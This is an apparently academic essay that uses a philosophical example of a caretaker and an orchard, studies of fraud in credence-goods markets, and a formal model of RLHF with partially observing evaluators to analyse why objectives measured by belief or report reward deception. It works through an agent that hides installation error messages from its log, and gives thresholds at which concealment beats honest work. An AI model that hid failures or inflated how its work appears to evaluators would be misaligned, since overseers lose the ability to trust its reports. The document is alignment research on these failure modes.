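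Truth-adjusted hedonism and the awareness requirement differ over pleasure from beliefs that are true by luck, and over awareness without pleasure. If Ana is pleased because of a wishful belief that happens to be true, the hedonist counts her pleasure in full, while Forrester's view gives it no value. If she knows that the trees are alive but is too exhausted to enjoy it, the hedonist finds nothing good in her state. Forrester thinks this second case is impossible, because he holds that being aware that a desire is fulfilled is itself a kind of pleasure. Smithies's case of the depressed sports viewer is a reason to doubt that claim.

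### The six cases scored

The table gives Ana's score in each of the six orchard cases. It assumes that her desire for the orchard to be alive has a strength of 8, that her true beliefs amount to knowledge, and that her pleasure or pain matches the strength of her desire. For truth-adjusted hedonism, it counts a false pleasure at half its value and pain in full, whether or not the pain rests on a mistake.

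| | Fulfilment only | SDS | Knowledge needed for benefit and harm | Knowledge needed for benefit only | Truth-adjusted hedonism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alive, and Ana believes it is alive** | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Alive, and Ana believes it is dead** | 8 | −8 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| **Alive, and Ana has no opinion** | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Dead, and Ana believes it is alive** | −8 | 8 | 0 | −8 | 4 |
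| **Dead, and Ana believes it is dead** | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| **Dead, and Ana has no opinion** | −8 | 0 | 0 | −8 | 0 |

The third column is close to Conjunctive Desire Satisfactionism, a theory that Yu describes in order to reject. On that theory, benefit requires a fulfilled desire and the belief that it is fulfilled, and harm requires an unfulfilled desire and the belief that it is unfulfilled. Yu objects with the case of two businessmen who want love and respect but have no opinion about whether they have them. One is loved and respected and the other isn't. The first seems to have the better life, but the theory gives both 0. They correspond to the two cases in the orchard example in which Ana has no opinion. The fourth column distinguishes the two men because it counts the unloved one as worse off than neutral, so Yu's objection depends on how the theory defines harm.

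### What defenders say about harm

On the standard desire theory, as Heathwood states it in the handbook, things go worse for someone when she wants something to be the case and it isn't. She needn't know that it isn't. Choo thinks the clearest examples of facts that affect people without their knowledge are harms, such as friends mocking you behind your back or someone spying on you.

Forrester states conditions only for benefits, and his examples suggest different views about harm. In one of them, Perry sees a trail of sugar on the floor of his rival's shop. He is glad that someone is making a mess but doesn't want to be making it himself, and then he notices that the leaking bag is in his own cart. Forrester says that Perry starts out well off and becomes worse off, though he was making the mess all along. This suggests that unfulfilled desires harm people only once they know the desires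 are unfulfilled. But Forrester also says that someone can be badly off while believing that she is well off. This implies that something is harming her without her knowledge if "badly off" means worse than neutral, but not if it means only that she lacks what would make her well off.

Heathwood later proposed that what is bad for people is getting what they are averse to, but this doesn't settle the question either. If Ana is averse to the orchard being dead, and it is dead, we can still ask whether this harms her before she finds out.

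### Faking success and hiding failure

The answer greatly affects what a well-meaning person should tell Ana. Suppose the trees have died, and the caretaker cares only about how well off Ana is. On SDS, sending old photographs gives her 8, saying nothing leaves her at 0, and telling the truth gives her −8. If both benefit and harm require knowledge, sending the photographs and saying nothing both leave her at 0. But telling her the truth still takes her down to −8, so she is 8 better off if the caretaker hides what happened.

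This affects his plans before anything has died. Suppose the orchard will survive the winter with probability *p*, and the post is so unreliable that silence tells Ana nothing. If the caretaker would send cheerful photographs whatever happened, she arguably wouldn't know that the trees were alive even when they were, since the photographs would look the same either way. When benefit and harm both require knowledge, his options come to this:

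| What the caretaker does | Orchard survives | Orchard dies | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports whatever happens | 8 | −8 | 16*p* − 8 |
| Reports only good news | 8 | 0 | 8*p* |
| Always sends cheerful photographs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the trees have a 90% chance of survival, full reporting is worth 6.4 and reporting only good news is worth 7.2. Selective reporting is better whenever the trees might die. It also makes their survival matter less to Ana's score, since saving the orchard raises the score by 16 if the caretaker reports everything but by only 8 if he intends to hide any failure.

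Ana herself would have a reason to avoid the truth. Opening a letter about the orchard has an expected value of 16*p* − 8 for her, so if she thinks the news is more likely to be bad than good, she should leave it sealed. Forrester wanted to explain why it is rational to find out whether one's desires are fulfilled, but with this rule for harm his explanation works only for people who think good news is more likely than bad.

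The obvious remedy is to require knowledge only for benefits, so that Ana's score is −8 whenever the trees are dead. The caretaker then gains nothing by staying silent, and he makes her worse off on average if always sending cheerful photographs keeps her from knowing about good outcomes. Ana should always open the letter, because it can raise her score from 0 to 8 and can't lower it.

But this remedy brings back the problem of remote desires in a worse form. If the traveller never hears what happened to the stranger, he gains nothing if she recovers but is worse off if she dies. Hoping for the best for people we will never meet again could therefore only harm us. To avoid this, the theory would have to restrict which unfulfilled desires can harm a person, perhaps to those about his or her own life, as Parfit suggests, or to those for things the person wants for his or her own sake, as Barrett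 does. Forrester had hoped that the awareness requirement would make such restrictions unnecessary.

The theory would also have to count distress. When Ana's cousin wrongly tells her that blight has killed the trees, both versions of the knowledge requirement give her 0, although she is grieving. Mathison argues that truth matters much less for unhappiness than for happiness. Romeo's grief is just as bad for him as it would be if Juliet were dead. Feldman had no clear intuition either way about a man pained by the false belief that his family doesn't love him, but Mathison's view seems right. Fanciullo's *Desire, Aversion, and Welfare* supports it by comparing a day of constant disappointment with a day spent staring at a wall and feeling nothing. The disappointing day seems worse, and whether people feel disappointed depends on what they think has happened, whether or not they are right.

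If distress is bad in itself, though, Ana is again better off if the failure is hidden from her. Let *g* be the badness of the grief she would feel. Telling her that the trees have died gives her −8 − *g*, and saying nothing leaves her at −8. The gain from silence is now *g* instead of 8, and it disappears only if knowing an unwelcome truth is itself worth at least *g* to her. That is plausible if she can still replant or is making plans around the orchard, but much less so if she is dying when she asks the caretaker how the trees are.

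## Why a target measured by belief or report rewards deception

A caretaker may hide the death of the trees from a dying Ana for her sake. If his pay depends on what she believes, a caretaker who only wants the money also has a reason to send her the same cheerful photographs. A better theory of well-being would remove the first caretaker's reason for deceiving her, but not the second's.

### Two sources of the incentive

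If SDS is true, a caretaker who aims at Ana's welfare can achieve his goal with a convincing old photograph, which takes less effort than watering the trees. The charge of ersatz well-being in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* applies to him as much as to people who deceive themselves.

Now suppose the goal is for the orchard to live, and Ana pays the caretaker according to how confident she is that it is alive. She uses her confidence as the measure because she has little else to go on, though she doesn't think it is the goal. An old photograph raises her confidence without helping the orchard, so here the deception exploits the measure.

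If philosophers established that Ana is better off if and only if the orchard is really alive, a caretaker who aimed at her welfare would no longer have a reason to send old photographs. A caretaker paid according to her confidence would have as much reason as before, because the discovery wouldn't change how confident the photographs make her. Requiring that Ana know the trees are alive wouldn't help either, because when the photographs fool her, she thinks she *knows* it and would say so if the caretaker asked.

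If SDS is true, Ana's confidence is a good measure of what matters for as long as she wants the orchard to live. This is an advantage, because it leaves no gap between goal and score to exploit. But most people who ask for a progress report want it to be good because the work is going well.

### From the score to the deception

The second source of the incentive doesn't depend on any theory of welfare. The argument for it has five steps.

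1. The caretaker's score depends on the state of the orchard only through what Ana believes or reports about it.
2. He can change what she believes by changing the orchard or by changing the evidence that reaches her.
3. An optimizer chooses whichever of these gives the higher score after costs.
4. A deception that Ana never detects takes nothing off the score.
5. So an optimizer will deceive her whenever this is cheaper, after allowing for the risk that she finds out.

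Step 1 defines a measured objective. Step 2 is usually true, but some evidence is much harder to change than a photograph. A caretaker could also raise his score by persuading Ana to want something easier. Step 3 is true of optimizers by definition, but not of everyone who works for pay, since many people would rather be honest than earn a little more.

Step 4 holds even though most people strongly want others not to deceive them, because that desire affects the score only if they discover the deception. Suppose Ana adds a question about the caretaker's honesty to her rating form and gives it ten times the weight of everything else. If the photographs have fooled her, she will give him full marks for honesty too, and he will benefit from a second false belief. She can mark him down and dock his pay only if she catches him.

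The argument can also be put in terms of evidence. If two outcomes give Ana the same evidence, she will have the same beliefs and give the same rating. Writing *e* for the evidence and *S* for the score before costs,

if *e*(*x*) = *e*(*y*), then *S*(*x*) = *S*(*y*).

This has the same form as the claim that two lives that feel exactly the same must be equally good. So an objective measured by belief or report ranks outcomes much as a mental-state theory would, even if the person who chose it is sure that facts outside the mind matter.

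None of the five steps includes an intention to mislead. In their survey *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) define deception without referring to intention. They call a signal deceptive if it gives the receiver a belief that conflicts with the sender's own, the receiver acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. This definition covers a machine that has no intentions in the ordinary sense, but not a caretaker who is fooled by his own flattering photographs. Yet Ana might well end up with such a caretaker if she tried several and kept the one whose photographs reassured her most.

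### The orchard in numbers

Suppose the caretaker's score is 100 times Ana's confidence that the orchard is alive, minus his costs. Looking after the trees costs him *c*. If he does so and sends honest photographs, Ana is 90% confident, because real trees have bare branches and the photographs show them. His score is then 90 − *c*.

He could instead let the trees die and stage photographs in a healthy orchard down the road, at a cost of 5. These leave Ana 95% confident, since he can choose the trees that look best. If she suspects nothing, his score is 95 − 5 = 90. But there is a probability *q* that she finds out. Her confidence then drops to zero and she imposes a penalty of *L*, and he has still spent the 5, so his score is −*L* − 5. On average, staging the photographs gives him

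(1 − *q*) × 95 − *qL* − 5 = 90 − *q*(95 + *L*).

This is more than 90 − *c*, and so deception pays, when

*c* > *q*(95 + *L*).

If looking after the trees costs 60 and there is no penalty, deception is more profitable than doing the work as long as the chance of detection is below 60/95, or about 0.63. A penalty of 200 lowers this threshold to 60/295, or about 0.20. The table gives the threshold for some other costs and penalties.

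| Cost of real care | No penalty | Penalty of 200 | Penalty of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 60 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 90 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

If Ana can never find out, the caretaker does better by deceiving her whenever real care costs anything. This is partly because the staged photographs are more convincing than the honest ones, which offsets the cost of staging them. If both kinds left her 90% confident, deception would be better only when *c* > 5 + *q*(90 + *L*), and a caretaker who could look after the trees for less than 5 would do so even with no risk of detection.

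These formulas don't include the orchard's value to Ana. How much she cares about it affects the caretaker's calculation only if it leads her to check more often or punish him more severely.

### What greater ability changes

A more able caretaker can look after trees more cheaply, which lowers *c*, but he can also stage photographs that are more likely to fool Ana, which lowers *q*. Deception pays when *c*/*q* is greater than 95 + *L*, so greater ability makes deception more attractive if it lowers *q* proportionally more than *c*.

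With a penalty of 200, the ratio has to exceed 295 for deception to be the better choice. A caretaker for whom real care costs 60 and the chance of detection is 0.3 has a ratio of 200, so he does better to look after the trees. If he improves until care costs 30 and the chance of detection is 0.03, his ratio is 1,000 and he does better to deceive. His motives haven't changed, so his earlier honest record was poor evidence of what he would do later. But if he improves mainly as a gardener, so that care costs 5 and the chance of detection is 0.2, the ratio drops to 25 and he does better to look after the trees.

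There are reasons to expect *q* to fall faster in many cases. Trees need water and years of growth however skilled the gardener is, while a forged photograph needs neither. People also tend to give harder tasks to more able agents, which keeps *c* high. But *q* depends on Ana as well as on the caretaker. A visit from her cousin would expose even a superb forger, and when the result is this easy to check, greater skill mostly makes the honest work easier.

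Chen, Fang and colleagues hold that AI systems with enough capability and incentive inevitably deceive when circumstances trigger it, and that the scope for strategic deception grows exponentially with capability. The orchard example supports a weaker claim, because greater ability makes it easier to deceive people but also removes some of the reason to. To support the stronger claim, they would have to show that, on most important tasks, the chance of detection falls faster than the effort honest work takes.

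### Services that buyers cannot judge

Among people, the incentive is easiest to study in markets for what economists call credence goods, such as car repairs. A driver whose mechanic says he has replaced the brakes may never be able to tell whether the car needed new ones, or even whether it got them, so the mechanic's pay depends on what the driver believes about the work. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, gives examples of other kinds of good, such as clothes, which buyers can inspect before buying, and wine, which they can judge after drinking it.

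*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) distinguishes three ways of exploiting this, using the example of a car with a leaking cooler. A mechanic undertreats the customer if he replaces only a gasket when the cooler is broken, overtreats her if he replaces the cooler when a gasket would have been enough, and overcharges her if he fits a gasket but bills her for a cooler. Ana's caretaker overcharges when he accepts pay for a year of pruning he never did.

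Needless repairs can also come from incompetence or excessive caution. Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2011), in *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, studied taxis in Athens because these explanations hardly apply to a detour. Drivers keep all the extra money from a longer route, whether they own the taxi or lease it. The researchers sent undercover passengers in groups of three, a minute or two apart, from the same stand to the same place, each with a hidden GPS logger recording the route. One passenger only gave the destination, in Greek. Another also asked in Greek whether the driver knew it, explaining that he wasn't familiar with the city. The third said the same in English, which suggested that he didn't know the national fare rules either.

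In the full sample of 348 rides on 16 routes in *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013), drivers' detours were about twice as long, on average, for passengers who admitted to not knowing the city as for locals. Drivers overcharged about 20% of the English speakers, compared with about 5% of the others. So they matched the fraud to what the passenger didn't know, taking longer routes with people who didn't know the way and presenting false bills mainly to people who didn't know the fares. Since the passengers otherwise wanted the same service, this is what one would expect if a lower chance of detection is what makes fraud profitable.

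Balafoutas adds that most of the drivers gave honest service, though his survey with Kerschbamer puts the share who took at least a short detour at about 45%. Many drivers passed up money that they could probably have taken safely, so people's behaviour can't be predicted from the incentive alone. The same survey reports that in laboratory markets for credence goods, less than a quarter of sellers behaved as the standard economic assumption of selfishness predicts.

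The dentists studied in *Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2017), who worked in the canton of Zurich, had more to gain from each deception. The researchers recruited a man in his twenties with very slight decay that hadn't gone beyond the enamel. Swiss guidelines tell dentists to leave such a tooth alone, and four dentists who examined him independently agreed. In 2016 the patient took the same X-ray to 180 dentists, drawn at random from the canton's 865, and asked each for a diagnosis and an estimate. Fifty of them, or 28%, recommended at least one filling. Their estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs (about $550), nearly all of which adult patients in Switzerland have to pay themselves.

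Some of these dentists may have been mistaken. Each proposed between one and six fillings, and together they picked out at least 13 different teeth, which looks more like confusion than deliberate deception. But the four reference dentists thought the case was easy to diagnose, and dentists with free time were more likely to recommend a filling. Each extra day's wait for an appointment lowered the likelihood by more than a percentage point. There is no obvious reason why dentists with free time would be worse at reading X-rays, so money probably explains at least part of the result.

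On half of the visits, the patient mentioned that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists give free advice and was waiting for an answer. This should have raised the chance of detection, but it had no significant effect on the recommendations. Perhaps the dentists he visited didn't take the website seriously, or expected a patient with two conflicting opinions to still trust the dentist who had examined him in person.

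### What reputation does

The risk to a seller's reputation does little to deter deception when detection is unlikely. In the orchard example, having a reputation to lose increases the penalty *L*. If the chance of detection is 0.01 and real care costs 60, the penalty has to reach 5,905 before looking after the trees is as profitable for the caretaker as deceiving Ana. And if Ana never finds out, she recommends him to her friends, so the deception improves his reputation.

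In a study by Henry Schneider that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, an undercover customer told garages either that she was new in town and looking for a reliable mechanic, or that she was about to leave. More than half of the repairs were unnecessary, and the prospect of her coming back changed neither the repairs nor their prices. It did lower the fee for the initial diagnosis by about 37%. Schneider's explanation is that mechanics use this fee to compete for customers' good opinion because customers can easily see it.

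A concern for reputation could even make honest sellers behave worse. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer give the example of a mechanic whose last two customers both needed a new engine. If the third needs one too, he may refuse to replace it to avoid looking like someone who always replaces engines. Laboratory experiments have found hardly any sign of this, but they have also found smaller benefits from reputation than theory predicts. Overall, their survey finds no significant or systematic effect of reputation on fraud in these markets.

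Online ratings seem to do somewhat better. In *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023) took computers they had tampered with to German repair shops and compared the prices with the shops' ratings. Shops with more positive ratings charged less, although reviewers wrote mainly about friendliness and whether the repair had worked. However, this held only for reviews that Yelp classed as trustworthy. Among the reviews Yelp filtered out, more praise went with higher prices. If some of those reviews were fake, the shops were deceiving future customers about their reputation, as well as deceiving current customers about their computers.

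Ratings and complaints may also help by making detection more likely. According to VoxEU's *How digital platforms reduce moral hazard*, Uber adjusts the fare on one trip in 170, while New York taxi passengers complain about only one in 6,356. These figures measure how easy it is to get redress, not how often drivers cheat. *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?* (Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi, 2021), which covers the same research, found that taxis drove about 7% further than necessary on airport routes, and further still with passengers from out of town. Uber drivers were more likely to detour on these routes when surge pricing was high, so making it easy to complain doesn't remove the temptation.

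### Early arguments about AI

Writers on AI worried about such targets well before anyone proved a theorem about the incentive or looked for its effects in models trained on human approval. In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) describes meeting a futurist who predicted that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were possible but said he would never take them. This surprised the futurist, who thought they would be far more fun than doing the work. The pill needn't deceive anyone, since people could take it knowing exactly what it was. It still illustrates the first source of the incentive, because if happiness were the only goal, the pill would achieve it and the discoveries would be unnecessary.

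In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom calls it "perverse instantiation" when an AI does what people asked for in a destructive way they didn't foresee. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the book, gives the example of an AI with the goal of making people smile, which manipulates their facial muscles instead of making them happy. A commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) recounts Bostrom's attempts to repair this goal. If the programmers forbid direct interference with facial muscles, the AI can stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy, it can put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres and leave them on permanently.

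A smile is a kind of reported satisfaction and happiness is a kind of felt satisfaction, so these examples cover both sources of the incentive. Everyone can agree that the paralysed smile exploits a measure. The electrodes simply achieve the goal if pleasure is all that matters, but otherwise they exploit a measure too. Bostrom's AI is powerful enough to bypass people's beliefs altogether. The caretaker needs much less power, because Ana herself reasons from the photograph to the high rating.

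In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) state the problem mathematically. They imagine an ideally intelligent agent that receives observations from its environment through a "delusion box". The box initially passes every observation on unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace any observation with another. They ask which of four kinds of agent would use the box.

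A reinforcement-learning agent tries to collect as much reward as possible, and its reward, a number between 0 and 1, arrives as part of its observations. It can therefore program the box to show a reward of 1 for ever. Let *P* be the probability it gives to there being such a box, and *r* the reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least *P* to the agent, and not using it is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*). So the agent will use the box, at the latest, when

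*P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

An agent that expects a reward of 0.9 by ordinary means has to be about 91% sure that the box exists, while one that expects 0.5 has to be only 67% sure. As with the caretaker, the temptation is greater when honest work brings less reward.

The second agent has a goal to reach, but its program defines success by its observations. Each step of delay halves the value of success. If faking the right observations takes 3 steps and reaching the goal takes 10, the agent will use the box once it thinks there is more than a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists. The third agent tries to predict its observations, and it uses the box to make them perfectly predictable.

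Only the fourth agent, which tries to learn as much as possible about its environment, avoids constant use of the box, because it can learn nothing about the world outside from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments rather than full proofs. Their agents are idealizations that no computer could run, and they face no penalty for using the box.

Ring and Orseau then allow the environment to alter the agent's program. In a simple version, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because the box already guarantees its reward and only a change to its program could take that away. Similarly, a caretaker whose photographs always convince Ana can neglect the trees, but he has a strong interest in keeping her from visiting.

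These agents deceive themselves, like Ana at the hypnotist's, whereas the caretaker deceives someone else, in effect putting a delusion box between Ana and the orchard. To prevent self-deception, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends that an agent calculate its success from an accurate model of its environment instead of from its raw observations, so that it would gain nothing by faking them. But Ana is part of the caretaker's environment, and if success means that she is confident, he can have an accurate model of the dead trees and still do best by sending her the photographs.

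## A mathematical model of feedback from people who see only part of the outcome

Many AI systems have a measured objective because of how developers train them. It is hard to write down what makes an answer helpful, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers collect many such preferences and train the system to produce what people are likely to prefer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all trained chatbots this way. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF leads to when the people giving feedback see only part of what the system did.

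### How RLHF turns choices into scores

In a simple form of RLHF, people compare pairs of results, such as two attempts at a task, and choose the better one in each pair. The developers then fit a model that scores every result so as to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Finally, they train the system by trial and error to produce results with high scores.

To get from choices to scores, they have to assume something about how people choose. The usual assumption is that people tend to choose the better result but make more mistakes when the two are close. If *G*(*x*) is the value of result *x* to the person, the probability that she chooses *x* over *y* is

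1 / (1 + exp(−β(*G*(*x*) − *G*(*y*)))),

where β measures how reliable she is. If β is 1, she chooses *x* about 73% of the time when it is better by 1, and about 95% of the time when it is better by 3.

The formula also gives the difference in value between *x* and *y* if we know how often she prefers *x* to *y*. Enough comparisons therefore determine the value of every result, apart from a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect the ranking. But this assumes that she sees the whole of each result, and someone who asks a chatbot to search the web usually sees its answer but not everything it read.

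### True and apparent return

Lang and colleagues call the true value of a result *s* its return, *G*(*s*). The evaluator sees only an observation *O*(*s*), such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. The model represents this belief as a probability *B*(*s*′ | *O*(*s*)) for each result *s*′ that might lie behind the observation. She then judges the result by the average value of these possibilities, weighted by how likely she thinks they are. This is the *apparent return*:

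*G_obs*(*s*) = the sum, over all *s*′, of *B*(*s*′ | *O*(*s*)) × *G*(*s*′).

As with Ana's ratings, results that look the same get the same score.

A policy is a system's way of acting, which makes some results more likely than others. Let *J* be the average true return of the results a policy produces, and *J_obs* their average apparent return. The user wants a high *J*. But if the developers assume that the evaluator sees everything, the scores they fit to her choices are apparent returns. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF therefore favours the policy with the highest *J_obs*. The same holds for direct preference optimization, a variant that trains the system on people's choices without a separate scoring model.

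### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The evaluator can be wrong about a result in two directions. The overestimation error *E*⁺ is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true one, and the underestimation error *E*⁻ is the amount by which it falls short:

*E*⁺(*s*) = max(0, *G_obs*(*s*) − *G*(*s*))

*E*⁻(*s*) = max(0, *G*(*s*) − *G_obs*(*s*)).

Writing *Ē*⁺ and *Ē*⁻ for the averages of these errors under a policy, Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behaviour by comparison with a reference policy, usually the truly best one:

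- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher *Ē*⁺ and a higher *J_obs* than the reference policy.
- It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower *Ē*⁻ and a lower *J*.

Overjustification can be a problem even though it makes the evaluator's estimates more accurate. In the paper's example, a doctoral student meets her supervisor for an hour each week. She could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. If she spends the whole hour on last week's work, the supervisor learns more about what she did, but they have no time to plan.

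The main theorem compares a policy *T* that is truly best with a policy *A* that looks best. Suppose a given result always produces the same observation. If *A* looks better than *T* but is actually worse, then *A* shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to *T*.

The proof is short. For any single result, at least one of the two errors is zero, so *G_obs* − *G* = *E*⁺ − *E*⁻. Averaging over the results of a policy gives

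*J_obs* − *J* = *Ē*⁺ − *Ē*⁻.

*A* looks better than *T* but is worse, so it has a higher *J_obs* and a lower *J*. Both sides of the equation are therefore greater for *A* than for *T*, which is possible only if *A* has a higher *Ē*⁺ or a lower *Ē*⁻. If *Ē*⁺ is higher, this is a case of deceptive inflation, because *A* also has a higher *J_obs*. If *Ē*⁻ is lower, this is a case of overjustification, because *A* also has a lower *J*.

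Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the theorem as an inequality:

(*J_obs*(*A*) − *J*(*A*)) − (*J_obs*(*T*) − *J*(*T*)) ≥ *J*(*T*) − *J*(*A*).

So if *A* is worth 10 less than *T*, the evaluator's error must favour *A* by at least 10 more than it favours *T*.

Most of this follows from the definitions, and it holds for any two policies when one looks better than the other but is worse. The important claim is the earlier one, that RLHF optimizes for *J_obs*. The theorem shows what must be happening when the best-looking policy is a bad one, but it doesn't imply that this is usually the case. As in *AI Deception*, neither definition refers to intentions.

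### The hidden error message

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that sets up software on someone's computer. It first installs drivers for a graphics card, which are worth 1 to the user. It can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on the card. Installing CUDA is worth 10, and a failed attempt is worth −5.

The evaluator sees only a log of messages. The agent can discard any error messages by adding a few characters to the installation command, so a failure leaves no trace in the log. The user dislikes hidden failures more than visible ones, so a hidden failure counts as −(5 + *r*).

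Suppose the log reports that the drivers are in place and then stops. Either the agent did nothing more, which is worth 1 in total, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error, which is worth 1 − 5 − *r*. If the evaluator gives the hidden failure a probability of *h*, the apparent return is

1 − *h*(5 + *r*).

A failure that shows up in the log has a return of 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding a failure therefore looks better than admitting it when 1 − *h*(5 + *r*) is greater than −4, or in other words when

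*h* < 5/(5 + *r*).

The chance that the installation succeeds doesn't affect this threshold, because the two commands give the same log and the same value when the installation succeeds. If *r* is 1, the agent does better by hiding errors unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure. If *r* is 10, the threshold is 33%, because an evaluator who minds hidden failures more also penalizes a silent log more.

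The table gives the averages when the installation has a 50% chance of success and *r* is 1.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True average | Apparent average if *h* = 0.5 | Apparent average if *h* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Tries to install CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

When *h* is 0.5, RLHF selects the policy of hiding errors. The evaluator overestimates that policy's results by 1.5 on average but judges the honest attempt accurately, so hiding errors is a case of deceptive inflation. When *h* is 0.9, she correctly rates the honest attempt highest. Lang and colleagues also trained agents on feedback from a simulated evaluator while varying *r* and *h*. The agents switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts.

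Suspicion doesn't always help, though. If the installation has only a 10% chance of success, stopping after the drivers is worth 1 and an honest attempt at CUDA is worth −2.5 on average, so the agent should stop. But if *h* is 0.9, stopping has an apparent return of −4.4, because it leaves the same log as a hidden failure. The honest attempt looks better, so RLHF selects it. The result is overjustification, in which the agent tries an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

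If the evaluator is less suspicious, RLHF selects hiding errors instead. When the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, stopping is the best policy, but no level of suspicion makes RLHF select it. This is because, if an attempt to install CUDA fails, an agent that hides its errors leaves the same log as one that stops without trying, and if the attempt succeeds, it leaves a better log.

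In a second task, the agent installs the programming language Python and then perhaps NumPy, a library for numerical work. The ordinary command for NumPy reports only errors, so a successful installation leaves the same log as no attempt. A verbose version of the command confirms success, but it fills the log with detail that the user would rather not see. If the evaluator thinks a log that doesn't mention NumPy probably means it was installed, skipping NumPy looks best to her. If she thinks it probably wasn't installed, the verbose command looks best. The ordinary command is the best choice, but it never looks best to her whatever she believes, because it looks the same as skipping NumPy when it succeeds and worse when it fails.

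### Allowing for the evaluator's limited view

If developers knew what evaluators believed on seeing each log, they could fit the scores by assuming that people compare apparent returns rather than true ones, and look for the true values that would explain the choices. Lang and colleagues tried this on four versions of the two tasks, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. In every version, *r*, or the penalty for the long log, was 1.

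| Task | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief about silence | Standard RLHF | Allowing for the limited view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% likely to be a hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% likely to be a hidden failure | Makes an honest attempt | Stops (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% likely to be a quiet success | Skips NumPy | Uses the ordinary command (best) |
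| NumPy | 50% | 10% likely to be a quiet success | Produces the long log | Uses the ordinary command (best) |

Lang and colleagues built four cases to show how standard RLHF fails, and it missed the best policy in all of them. When the method accounted for the evaluator's limited view, it found the best policy in three. The researchers attribute the success in the second CUDA case to luck, because in both CUDA cases the evaluator's choices are compatible with more than one set of values.

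This happens because a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. From her choices, the developers can therefore infer only the average value she gives to the two kinds of success. Suppose she thinks they are equally likely and values each at 10. Someone with the same beliefs who valued an ordinary success at 0 and a success with the error-hiding command at 20 would make exactly the same choices, so the developers could not distinguish the two people however much feedback they collected. If the developers' method inferred the second set of values, it would train the agent to hide errors, even though its model of the evaluator's beliefs was perfect.

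In symbols, let *G* be a list of numbers, one for each result, and let *B* be a matrix with a row of probabilities for each observation. Multiplying them gives *BG*, the apparent return of each observation, and her choices depend only on the differences between these. Now let *G*′ be −10 for an ordinary success, +10 for a success with the error-hiding command, and 0 for everything else. The row of *B* for a successful log gives

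½ × (−10) + ½ × 10 = 0,

and the other rows also give 0. So *BG*′ = 0, and *G* + *G*′ leads to the same choices as *G*.

The general theorem is that a list of values fits all of the evaluator's choices if and only if it has the form

*G* + *G*′ + *c*,

where *c* is a constant, *BG*′ = 0, and *G*′ is a list that could arise by adding up values for the stages each result passes through. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such *G*′ the *ambiguity* and write it as ker *B* ∩ im Γ. Here ker *B* contains the lists that *B* turns into zeros, and im Γ contains those that come from adding up stages. Her choices settle what she wants, apart from the constant, only if the ambiguity contains nothing but a list of zeros.

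The condition about stages explains why the NumPy task has no ambiguity. The evaluator can't tell a quiet success from a skipped installation, but she can identify other results that share stages with the skipped installation, and their values are enough to calculate its value. The value of a quiet success then follows from the average.

When ambiguity remains, allowing for the evaluator's limited view can produce a worse policy than ignoring it. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some of the values that fit her choices lead to a worse policy than standard RLHF. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing whatever does best under the least favourable values that fit the feedback. This is sensible when the values that fit lie within a narrow range. In the CUDA task, however, they include arbitrarily low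 values for an ordinary success, so unless the range is limited, this method would never install CUDA in the ordinary way.

More sophisticated analysis of the same choices won't remove the ambiguity, because the choices don't contain the information needed to resolve it. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about evaluators with limited attention.

Developers would also have to model the evaluator's beliefs accurately. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors about her beliefs cause only small errors about her values. Larger errors may be hard to notice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses the related problem of inferring people's preferences from their actions. A model that fits their actions perfectly can still give the wrong preferences if it is based on a wrong assumption about what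 they believe.

### Random logs and imperfect choices

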